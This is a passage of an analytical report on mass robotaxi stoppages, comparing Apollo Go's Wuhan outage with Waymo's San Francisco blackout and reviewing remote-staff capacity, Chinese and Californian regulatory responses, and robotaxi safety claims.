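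Wang instead says the car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. Both accounts may be true if the emergency line finally answered while help was on its way. But if the Apollo Go driver took the wheel, the car's departure shows that its motor and steering worked and is little evidence about its driving software.

A passenger named Zhou told City News Service that the ride began at around 20:30 and the car stopped a little over ten minutes later, shortly before the first call to the police. Zhou spent a long time calling the in-car emergency contact and the app's customer service. The agents promised a specialist, but nobody had come after an hour and a half, and passing traffic police rescued Zhou. In a post on the social network Rednote, quoted by Information Age, another passenger said every agent had replied that a specialist was already on the way, and dismissed the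 replies as "useless platitudes".

Some of these accounts may describe the same person. The livestreamer Luka, who made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes according to Insurance Journal (2026), may be Lu. The passenger in 凤凰网's August report, who dialled the hotline more than 20 times and whose SOS calls the system also cut off, may be Lu too. The evidence for long waits is consistent, but it may come from only a handful of people.

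Compensation also varied between passengers. Zhou paid the full fare, and customer service did not mention compensation. Lu received free trips and vouchers, and another passenger got a half-price coupon. Zhou spoke to reporters within a day of the outage, so Baidu may have refunded the fare later, but the company does not seem to have had a standard offer ready that night.

Apollo Go's customer service agents may not have known that many cars had stopped. When City News Service contacted them, a representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction and could look into a problem only with a vehicle number. If agents handled every call this way, they would treat each stopped car as a separate case, even when the cars shared the same fault.

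### A hundred calls before ten agents

The cars in a fleet share remote staff, and it makes commercial sense to employ enough staff for calls that arrive independently. Baidu has not published its staffing, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a fleet makes 100 calls in ten hours and each takes six minutes. That is 600 minutes of work, enough to keep one agent busy for the whole ten hours.

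One agent would be enough only if the calls came exactly six minutes apart. Real calls bunch together, so the company might employ two agents. The average caller would then wait about two minutes if call lengths varied randomly around six minutes.

Now suppose all 100 calls arrive together and ten agents are on duty. The agents take ten calls immediately and another ten every six minutes. The last ten callers wait through nine rounds, or 54 minutes.

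| Agents on duty | Average wait for 100 simultaneous calls | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 4 hours 54 minutes |
| 10 | 27 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 50 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

Fifty agents would keep the waits short, but on an ordinary day each would be busy only 2 per cent of the time. Few companies would pay for that many agents without a rule requiring it.

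The waits could also be longer than the table shows. If the fault that stopped the cars prevents agents from seeing where the cars are, each call takes more time. At 12 minutes a call, the last of the 100 callers would wait 108 minutes for one of ten agents. Callers who hear a busy tone redial. If 90 people try again every two minutes, the phone system receives 45 attempts a minute, and who gets through depends on luck. This might explain why one SOS call connected in seconds while the system dropped others, but the times of the calls are not public.

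A company can make better use of its agents by having them answer the passengers in most danger first. If 20 of the 100 cars were in live traffic lanes and agents took those calls first, the last of these passengers would wait six minutes instead of up to 54. The average wait across all callers would still be 27 minutes, because passengers in safer places would wait longer. A recorded message could shorten the queue by saying that the company knows about the fault and explaining how to get out safely. If the message satisfied half the callers, the longest wait would fall to 24 minutes.

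Sorting calls this way requires software that can assess and reassign them. Smith has seen inadequate systems for this across the automated-driving industry, and warns that a poor one can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

Cars that need a recovery crew wait in a second, slower queue. An agent can take the next call immediately, but a crew has to drive to the next car, often through the jam that the stopped cars have caused. Suppose 20 crews share 100 cars, and each car takes ten minutes to reach and ten minutes to move. The crews would reach the last cars after 90 minutes. If traffic lengthened each drive to 30 minutes, reaching the last cars would take three hours and ten minutes.

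In Wuhan, the police in effect supplied extra crews. This probably shortened the waits considerably, but it took up officers' time on an evening when stopped cars were already disrupting the city's main roads.

### San Francisco's blackout of December 2025

There is a much better record of how robotaxis overwhelmed Waymo's staff on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco knocked out many of the city's traffic lights.

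Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They made each crossing safer, but the same staff had to handle all the requests, and hundreds of cars were driving through the blackout.

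Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon. At about 15:00 the company began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 17:00, and at 17:55 Waymo suspended the service and stepped up efforts to park cars or return them to the depot.

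A car that received an answer could soon rejoin the queue, because it drove on to the next dark junction and might ask again. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 had been free to help San Francisco, each answer had taken 30 seconds, and the 829 cars that Waymo counted in the blackout area had asked at the same moment, the last car would have waited five and a half minutes for an operator.

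Some of the staff work in the Philippines, which alarmed a member of the city's Board of Supervisors at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference. This is plausible, since as long as their connection works, a backlog depends on how many people are answering and how quickly. Smith had earlier suggested that the blackout might have cut off wireless communication altogether. This is unlikely for most of the cars, because a car without a connection could not have added to the spike in requests.

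### What the stops cost the city

Between noon and 23:00, the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. KQED and the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of the stops.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 manual retrievals. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records showed at least four. The city's figure is the better minimum because it comes from the people who moved the cars.

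It is less clear how long the cars stood still. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, and it treats its detailed stoppage reports to the CPUC as confidential. The best figures on waiting come from the city's emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between roughly 15:00 and 20:00. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls in total, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

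The fire department identified three incidents in which Waymo cars hindered its work:

- At 14:20 the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it to make room for other units.
- An ambulance dispatched at 17:14 met a disabled Waymo car. Staff called the hotline at 17:28 and again at 17:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 17:40 a Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher who called at 17:43 was still on hold ten minutes later, although the city had twice sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area.

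The substation incident happened well before 17:00, although Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours of the blackout. The blocked fire engine shows that a single car can do serious harm before any backlog develops, though one such case does not contradict Waymo's figures on confirmation requests.

The city counted 42 incidents with automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count is probably too low, as SFMTA argues, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Most of the reports came between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not free the cars that were already stuck.

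Emergency services had little capacity to spare for the robotaxis. Dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department received 58 per cent more calls than usual. The large majority were not about robotaxis, but the blackout that stopped the cars had also trapped people in lifts and set off alarms.

In San Francisco, traffic signals began going dark about five hours before requests spiked. The trouble in Wuhan had no known outside trigger and seems to have spread within minutes. Many Waymo cars stood still because they were waiting for an answer, so more remote staff could have prevented some of the stops. If Apollo Go's cars had lost contact with the backend, as seems most likely, more agents would have shortened passengers' waits but not prevented the stops.

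California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the CPUC both said they were looking into the blackout, but neither appears to have published findings by the start of December 2026. In August, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo. Waymo had submitted the plan because it was expanding its service area and adding a new vehicle, so the approval was not a judgment on what happened during the December blackout.

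### Planning for the next emergency

Smith and Wansley (2026), two legal scholars, argue in *Regulating Robotaxis* that companies left to themselves will prepare too little for emergencies. A company that maximises profit stops adding cars when another one would cost more than it would earn, and a car needed only in a hurricane earns almost nothing. Higher fares in an emergency could make that car worth adding, but most US states ban price-gouging. California generally limits emergency price rises for essential goods and services to 10 per cent.

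They propose that emergency officials decide how large a fleet the state's plans require, and that regulators divide the responsibility among companies by market share. The state could subsidise the extra cars. During an evacuation, officials could temporarily control where robotaxis go, and passengers would ride free, with the state repaying the companies. Companies would also have to take part in simulations of lost communications, staff shortages and roads where police direct traffic by hand.

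The reserve fleet would do little to help in Wuhan and San Francisco, which had too many cars that could not move. More cars with the same number of remote staff would have made Waymo's backlog worse. But the argument about incentives applies equally to agents and recovery crews, who would also be idle on most days. A reserve of trained staff may therefore be more useful than a reserve of cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, similarly called for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations.

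The simulations are more directly useful, because they could reveal an overloaded hotline before an ambulance crew needs it. SFMTA and the city's police, fire and emergency departments asked the CPUC to require something similar. Each company would write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, test it in joint exercises and revise it as the fleet grew. The city also wants to know where cars stop and for how long, so it can judge whether a plan is adequate.

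Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The city's records give reason to doubt that voluntary improvement is enough. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

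Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests now also triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. According to SFCTA, the company has given its hotline staff more training and created a form of triage for operational problems. At the March hearing, however, it would not say how many people it had added for surges, or commit to connecting its software to the city's messages about areas to avoid.

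Since 1 July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Meeting that standard for passengers' calls would be extremely expensive, since 100 simultaneous callers would need 100 agents. Meeting it for first responders would take only a few people. The dispatchers' 31 calls came about once every ten minutes on average. If the calls arrived independently and each took six minutes, three people who did nothing else could answer about 97 per cent immediately. Calls in an emergency tend to cluster, so a careful company would want a few more people.

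Even when remote staff answer promptly, they may be unable to move the car. San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that this sometimes happens and that firefighters then have to move the car themselves. The DMV has updated its rules on remote operation and on how companies work with first responders, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly.

Baidu has announced no comparable changes. Waymo's were aimed mainly at dark traffic lights, and other conditions have stopped its cars since. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the robotaxis that ran out of power after the fireworks in July blocked traffic for hours. Remote advice could not recharge their batteries, so they had to wait for crews. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company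 paused service in the city on 18 November after several cars caused jams on flooded streets.

Five days later, Waymo agreed with the mayor to pause rides across the Bay Area ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An early pause is probably the most reliable way to avoid a queue for help, but it requires a forecast, and there was none for the Wuhan outage. It also leaves residents without robotaxis in bad weather, when people who have given up their own cars may most need a ride.

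## What Chinese regulators did after the outage

Apollo Go stopped taking orders in Wuhan on 1 April, and no one reported hailing one of its cars there again until four months later. In the meantime Chinese regulators froze new robotaxi licences and issued a mandatory safety standard, and in late August the government sent the national legislature a revised road safety law. Such measures can make a shared fault less likely, reduce the number of cars it can stop, or limit the harm once they have stopped. Few of the measures deal with the backend, where the Wuhan fault most probably lay.

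### The suspension and the licence freeze

It is unclear who decided to stop the service in Wuhan. Customer-service staff said that the company had suspended orders, while unnamed people told Bloomberg that operations were suspended during the local authorities' investigation. The difference may not matter much, because Baidu could hardly have kept the cars running against the city's wishes. The suspension temporarily removed all three kinds of risk in Wuhan, but residents lost a cheap taxi service. Some drivers told 王 that traffic flowed better without the robotaxis.

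In early April the industry ministry and two other agencies, probably the ministries of public security and transport, met officials from cities with robotaxis or robotaxi trials. The agencies told local governments to carry out full self-reviews and monitor safety more closely. Reuters described the order as covering road tests of connected vehicles.

Bloomberg reported on 29 April that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles. The story, which ran in Malaysia's The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, cited unnamed sources. They said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities, and that it was unclear how long this would last. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the three ministries did not respond to questions. The freeze probably happened, since later reports describe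 its end, and 虎嗅, citing Caixin, says several robotaxi companies expanded more slowly after regulators ordered the reviews.

The freeze applied to the whole industry. Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's Chinese competitors, said their existing services were running normally, and Pony AI added that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. The freeze allowed for this, because a company can prepare for a new city before it has a licence to operate there. Both companies' shares still fell by about 2 per cent that day, and Baidu's by as much as 3.9 per cent.

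A freeze on growth limits the number of cars exposed to a fault, but the effect over a few months is modest. If a fleet of 1,000 cars was doubling every year, a little slower than Apollo Go's orders were growing, three months without new cars would have kept about 190 off the road. The original 1,000 would still have been exposed to the same shared fault.

The stronger argument for the freeze is that it gave regulators time to check whether other companies' cars had the same weakness. How well they used that time depends on what the self-reviews involved. A city could have asked each operator to disconnect some cars from the backend and show how the cars responded, or it could have collected written assurances. No regulator appears to have published the results. Cities that compete for robotaxi companies also have a reason not to look too hard for faults in their own trials.

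Regulators had frozen approvals before, for several months starting in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested against Apollo Go because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, according to The Star. That freeze was a response to public anger about employment, not to a failure in the cars. Regulators therefore seem to use licences to slow the industry as a whole, which they can do quickly but which does not correct any particular defect.

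### Permits resume, and cars return to part of Wuhan

By July regulators had begun to issue permits again in some cities. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, which cites The Straits Times and its unnamed sources, reports that the self-driving company Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) also reported on 23 July that robotaxi authorisations were in force again. The freeze therefore lasted about three months, but it may not have ended everywhere, because the AutoTechInsight report, the more specific of the two, refers only to some cities.

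Apollo Go had stopped running in several cities besides Wuhan, and it returned to some of them before the freeze ended. A passenger in Guangdong told 王 they had seen its test cars in Dongguan and Shenzhen in late May. By late June the service was running normally in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou, but Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou, Jiaxing and some other cities still had no service. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city, but anyone who tried to order a ride there was told that no cars were available. One resident found rows of Apollo Go cars under covers in a remote car park.

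The returning cars had large blue-green markings and a new safety card showing where to find the emergency door pull and the escape hammer. The card could limit harm in a fire or crash. It would have helped less on 31 March, when the doors opened but passengers were afraid to step into fast traffic.

Reports conflict on whether service resumed in Wuhan itself. On 3 August 凤凰网, citing another outlet, wrote that people could hail Apollo Go cars in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang, three neighbouring areas in the south-west of the city. FintecDaily also reported that users had hailed cars in some districts. But in November local authorities described only road tests in the development zone, ahead of a phased return to commercial trials. 虎嗅 reported the authorities' answer but also wrote that some areas had gradually resumed operations.

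Both can be true if the cars that people hailed in August were running under a test or demonstration permit. Chinese rules distinguish several stages that a passenger might not be able to tell apart. For example, the consultation draft of Shanghai's rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法*, lists road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation and commercial operation. Apollo Go may also have reopened in August and later withdrawn, or the authorities may have been describing only the development zone. Knowing which permit the cars ran under in August would resolve the question. In each case, the citywide service that existed before the outage had not returned by late November.

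A phased return limits the disruption any fault can cause, because a small fleet in three districts cannot block roads all over Wuhan. That protection disappears as the fleet grows back, unless Baidu has also changed the systems the cars share. Meanwhile, Baidu's fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, 虎嗅 reports, although the company did not disclose how many cars it had there. If it added many, part of the risk removed from Wuhan has moved to Shenzhen.

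### The mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026

China's new standard for automated driving is the measure most relevant to a lost connection. The industry ministry finished the version for final approval on 16 June and opened it to public comment from 17 to 24 June, according to Xinhua's *事关汽车自动驾驶系统安全，相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026). The national standards authorities issued the standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that the final text is now public and covers remote assistance.

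This project predates the outage. The ministry had been organising the drafting since 2025 and published a draft in February 2026. A recommended standard from 2024 already covered what a system should do when it can no longer drive normally (Code of China, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle*, 2024). The main legal change is that compliance becomes compulsory. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from a European standards office in China, describes the new standard as a legally binding minimum safety requirement for market access.

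According to 王, the approval draft let Level 4 cars receive remote assistance but stated that the driving system should not depend on it to drive. If communication became unstable or remote assistance failed, the car had to respond reasonably using its own equipment, such as by stopping safely in a minimal risk condition. A moving car could leave automated mode only by switching safely to one of a few set states.

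These provisions are very probably in the final standard, which the authorities approved only five weeks after the comment period closed. The ministry's announcement, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), is less specific, but it confirms that the standard sets out when a car must begin a minimal risk strategy and how it must carry one out. The standard also requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver.

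How much this would have helped in Wuhan depends on what counts as a reasonable response. 王 takes the draft to mean that a car that cannot reach the backend should slow down and pull over instead of freezing. If testers read it that way, a lost connection would still end a hundred trips, but most of the cars would finish at the roadside, where they would do much less harm. If testers accept a stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition, a fleet could behave as Apollo Go's did and still comply.

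Either reading is plausible. EVMagz's account of an earlier draft mentions changing lanes and stopping without obstructing traffic only as something the manoeuvre could include, in a passage about drivers who fail to take over. The ministry also says that its core requirements are consistent with the new UN rules, which leave the choice of stopping place open. But the comparison with a human driver favours the stricter reading, because an attentive taxi driver whose phone lost its signal on an elevated expressway would keep driving, or at least take the next exit.

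The standard would offer less protection against bad data. A car that receives a corrupted map has not lost its connection and is not waiting for remote assistance, so the provisions 王 describes would not obviously apply, leaving only the general safety requirements.

Testing also has limits. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file, the documents in which it argues that the system is safe. An independent laboratory will then test the system on a track, on roads and in simulation. The laboratory can easily cut one car's connection to see whether the car can operate safely without it, but this test cannot show whether a fault in a login service or server could disconnect the whole fleet at once. Only the safety file could cover such a fault, and inspectors would have to ask about it.

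Other Chinese rules come closer to the chance of a shared fault. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and advises readers to check the official documents, lists several:

- **Software updates.** GB 44496-2024, a mandatory standard, covers how manufacturers manage updates, including those sent over the air. It applies to vehicle types that seek approval from 1 July 2026, so it may not reach older robotaxis.
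- **Cloud platforms.** In August 2026 four agencies began a one-year campaign on vehicle quality. Among other things, they are checking whether cloud platforms have adequate security and whether companies keep complete logs for investigations.
- **Incident data.** The industry ministry is drafting a mandatory standard for sending reports of safety events from cars and company platforms to a national supervision platform. The project began formally on 30 September 2026 and has an 18-month schedule.

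The update standard could make a faulty release less likely. The checks on cloud platforms concern attackers and data more than ordinary server failures, so they are less relevant to what probably happened in Wuhan. A national reporting system could limit the harm, because officials would see within minutes that dozens of cars were stopping, without waiting for passengers to call the police. It would also preserve evidence outside the company, which might have spared the public eight months of guessing about the cause.

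### The road safety law

On 25 August the government submitted a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The draft has 170 articles, and Articles 95 to 103 form a new chapter on automated vehicles. The legislature took public comments until 26 September. The revision was still a draft on 21 November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, so its provisions were not yet binding.

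OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* presents the revision as a result of the outage. This is unlikely to be right as it stands. An AI system generated the entry, and the Ministry of Public Security had already proposed a revision in 2021. According to China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), the stated aims when Justice Minister He Rong introduced the bill were to balance safety with the growth of automated driving and electric bicycles, and to address problems such as drunk driving and abandoned cars. The outage may have added urgency, but most of the bill does not concern robotaxis.

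Article 97 would make the manufacturer or importer deal with the penalty when a car breaks traffic rules while driving itself, unless the company can prove that the automated driving function was not involved. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that this suits the technology because the system is doing the driving. The draft also forbids cars that stop temporarily on a road from obstructing others, according to 新京报's *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026). Each of a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes might therefore count as a separate violation.

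The draft would probably give manufacturers little incentive to prevent such stoppages. Under the draft, a driver who causes an accident while using a phone is fined 200 to 500 yuan. If a manufacturer were fined the same amount for each stopped robotaxi, a hundred of them would cost it 20,000 to 50,000 yuan, at most a quarter of the price of one RT6. Article 97 also names the manufacturer and not the operator, although an operator may run the backend. A manufacturer might also argue that a failed server or mobile link is not part of the automated driving function.

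Article 98 would let the police obtain a car's data when they investigate a crash, and require the manufacturer to cooperate. In Wuhan, the rear-end collisions would have given the police access to data from the cars involved. The article would not cover the many cars that stopped without being hit, though their records would be just as useful for finding a shared cause. Extending it to any stoppage that blocks a road would cover those cars too, at little cost to manufacturers, which already have to record the data.

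The most useful provision for common-mode failures is Article 101. It would have the Ministry of Public Security and other departments assess the road safety risks of automated driving functions. If they found a danger, the authorities could order the manufacturer to suspend the function or recall the cars. A thorough assessment could find a shared weakness before it stops a fleet. Suspending one defective system would also be fairer than freezing every company's licences. But the article refers to driving functions and systems, and officials would have to decide whether that includes the servers that support them.

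### Shanghai's 15-minute rule

Local governments also regulate robotaxis, and some of their rules cover what happens after a car stops. Shanghai's new rules on testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a driverless car that cannot continue driving must reach a minimal risk condition, and the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The rules also require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval. Shanghai was replacing rules from 2021, so it may have planned much of this before the outage.

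The staffing rule would greatly shorten the queue for help. With one remote officer for every three cars, a fleet of 1,000 would have at least 334 on duty, about 14 times as many per car as Waymo had. If 100 cars stopped, every passenger could speak to someone immediately. If all 1,000 stopped and each call took six minutes, the last passenger would wait 12 minutes. The rule would be expensive because employing a third of a person per car would use up much of the money saved by removing the driver. Remote officers also need a connection to see or guide a car, so after a backend failure they might be able to do little more than talk to passengers by phone.

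The 15-minute rule suits a single breakdown better than a mass stoppage. If a crew needs ten minutes to reach a car and ten to move it, the crew cannot get to a second car within the limit, so a company would need 100 crews to reach 100 stopped cars in time. If "dispatch" means only that staff must set out within 15 minutes, the rule is much easier to meet, but passengers could still wait an hour on an elevated road. For mass stoppages, a regulator could also set a deadline for clearing all of a company's cars from major roads, and test this in a drill with dozens of cars.

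## Does central control make automated transport fragile?

Rules such as Shanghai's deadline can limit the harm when an operator's cars stop together, but they leave the operator in charge of the whole fleet. A more sweeping view is that central control is itself the problem. Central control here means that an operator dispatches, updates and can withdraw its cars through a backend. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

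1. The cars of one operator share systems.
2. A fault in a shared system can reach many cars at once.
3. Cars that lose contact with the backend stop where they are.
4. A city that relies on the cars has no quick substitute for them.
5. Central control therefore turns small faults into city-wide disruption.

### Shared systems and cars that stop

Cruise's two outages in 2022 are good evidence that robotaxis share systems and that one fault can affect many vehicles. The fault can be very small, as in CrowdStrike's update.

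An operator can limit how much its cars share, for instance by dividing the backend into separate groups, but the groups usually still have some systems in common. Companies also have little commercial reason to separate them further, since mass stoppages hardly change the average number of stops, as the beta-factor example showed.

The premise that cars stop where they are when they lose their connection is weaker. They probably did so in Wuhan, but central control does not require it. Industry analysts told Wang that a communication failure should not paralyse a large fleet. Many of the cars that stood still in the San Francisco blackout were able to drive, and Waymo's cars normally proceed by themselves once staff have advised them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

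A car that has lost only its connection can usually drive to an exit and park, though Baidu could argue that a car with corrupted data should stop. If every disconnected car parked this way, a backend failure would interrupt rides but leave the roads clear. China's national standard may require similar behavior from July 2027, depending on how testers read it. Operators can therefore make this premise false, at least for lost connections, without giving up central control.

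### A hundred stopped cars in two cities

Wuhan had substitutes for its robotaxis, contrary to the premise that a city has none. If Apollo Go had 1,000 cars there and each made 20 trips a day, the fleet made 20,000 trips a day. At two trips per person, the city's 14 million residents would make 28 million, so the robotaxis' share was below 0.1 per cent. When the service disappeared for months, residents lost a cheap ride but still had taxis, buses and the metro. Cars blocking the road caused the disruption on 31 March, and any shortage of rides contributed very little.

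Dependence on robotaxis could grow. Morgan Stanley has estimated that China's robotaxi fleet could reach 1 million cars by 2035, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). If each car made 20 trips a day and they all worked in cities with a combined 200 million residents, they would carry about 5 per cent of trips there. Some districts would probably rely on them much more, particularly late at night.

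Comparing two hypothetical cities, each with 1 million trips a day, shows how much the robotaxi share matters. Robotaxis carry 1 per cent of trips in one city and 30 per cent in the other, and each car makes 20 trips a day.

| | Robotaxis carry 1% of trips | Robotaxis carry 30% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi trips a day | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Cars in the fleet | 500 | 15,000 |
| Share of the fleet that 100 stopped cars represent | 20% | 0.7% |
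| Cars stopped by a fault that reaches a fifth of the fleet | 100 | 3,000 |
| Extra trips for other transport if the whole service closes | 1% | 43% |

A hundred stopped cars would block roads about equally badly in both cities. If each car were out of service for two hours, the operator would lose about 170 trips in either city. Those trips would be easier to replace in the city with more robotaxis, because 14,900 other cars would still be running.

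Greater dependence is dangerous because the same fault could stop many more cars. If it stopped a fifth of each fleet, the larger fleet would have 3,000 cars standing in the road. An operator that needed 20 crews to clear 100 cars would need 600 crews to clear 3,000 in the same time.

Closing the service afterwards would also be much harder. Buses and taxis could absorb 1 per cent more trips without much trouble, but not 43 per cent, even if many people walked or stayed at home. Regulators in such a city might hesitate to keep a faulty fleet off the road for four months, even with good reason. Dependence would therefore weaken one of the main powers the authorities had in Wuhan.

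Many cities already depend this heavily on a metro, which is also centrally controlled, and few people see that as a reason to close it. Unlike a stopped train, however, a stopped robotaxi can block the road that replacement buses need.

### Withdrawing a fleet during a flood

Central control also lets an operator withdraw or repair thousands of cars at once, which no city can do with human drivers. Waymo used this power on 18 November 2026, when a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the company had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before closing the service shortly after 11 a.m. The closure covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay and was still in force at 3 p.m.

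It came too late for some cars. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that at about 10:20 a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Around the same time, a passenger crossing the city had been in a Waymo car for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over about ten times. The passenger could no longer reach support and guessed that this was probably because too many people were calling.

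Even so, only a few cars appear to have caused serious obstructions. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists two, and Barmann mentions reports of several on Oak Street. Waymo had 829 cars in the area of the December blackout, so reducing the fleet beforehand probably helped. ABC News reported that the company scheduled its pause for the next storm to start at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, a day before forecasters expected the tides to peak.

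Waymo's record of fixing problems across its fleet is more mixed. In May 2026 it suspended freeway trips across the United States, and all service in Atlanta, while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to Quartz (2026). Six months later its cars were again getting stuck on flooded streets and entering construction zones. An operator can quickly send new software to every car, but the software may not solve the problem.

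Withdrawing a fleet works well against floods and defects that engineers find in time, but it works poorly against a backend failure, because the operator needs a working connection to withdraw the cars. During the blackout, Waymo could tell its cars to pull over and park, but Baidu could not have done this if Apollo Go's cars had lost contact with the backend.

### Robin Li's tenfold safety claim

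Defenders of robotaxis can argue that the cars make roads safer on average even if fleets sometimes stop together. On 17 November 2026, Robin Li told business leaders at the APEC summit that robotaxis in service had a safety record about ten times as good as human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). In that report the claim is about robotaxis in general, but the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026) applies it to Apollo Go. Neither article gives a crash rate, and neither does Baidu's safety page, Apollo Go's *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*, which advertises 300 million kilometres of safe driving.

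Baidu has offered two possible grounds for the number, and the first is insurance claims. Li Fusheng (2024) reported in China Daily that Baidu vice-president Wang Yunpeng had put Apollo Go's insurance claims over two years at one-fourteenth of those for human drivers. Robin Li later cited this figure in a speech where he also called robotaxis at least ten times safer, according to a rough transcript in Asia Business Outlook. Pan's slides also present the two numbers together.

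The other ground is a forecast, not a record of what robotaxis have done. According to a digest by Caixin Global (2024), Baidu has said that self-driving could reduce accidents by 90 per cent, citing data in which human error accounts for 94 per cent of road deaths. A 90 per cent reduction would be tenfold, but the forecast assumes that software removes nearly all human errors and adds very few of its own.

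The insurance figure is better evidence, though hard to interpret. Asia Insurance Review's *Baidu founder Robin Li* (2025) reported it as an accident rate, but an operator can pay for minor damage without making a claim. The published accounts do not specify whether Baidu counted claims per car or per kilometre. Wang gave the figure in May 2024, when many Apollo Go cars still carried safety staff, so it does not measure fully driverless cars alone.

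Baidu also reports no deaths or major injuries. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Apollo Go had driven 140 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel by October 2025. Zero deaths over that distance is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one death per 47 million kilometres. Americans drive more than 100 million kilometres for each road death. A fleet would need to cover several billion kilometres to demonstrate a death rate one-tenth of theirs.

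Waymo (2026) provides a fuller comparison. Over 170 million miles, its cars were in 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. That makes them about 12 times as safe by the first measure and five to six times as safe by the second. Fortune (2025) reported that a study by the insurer Swiss Re, which Waymo commissioned, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims. These results make Li's claim plausible for a good robotaxi, but they cannot confirm it for Apollo Go.

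If the benefit is anything like this large, it should outweigh the injuries from an occasional mass stoppage. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or 46 a year. A yearly stoppage on the scale of Wuhan's would have to cause 46 such crashes to cancel that gain. But a city with fewer crashes can still be fragile, because a row of stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance.

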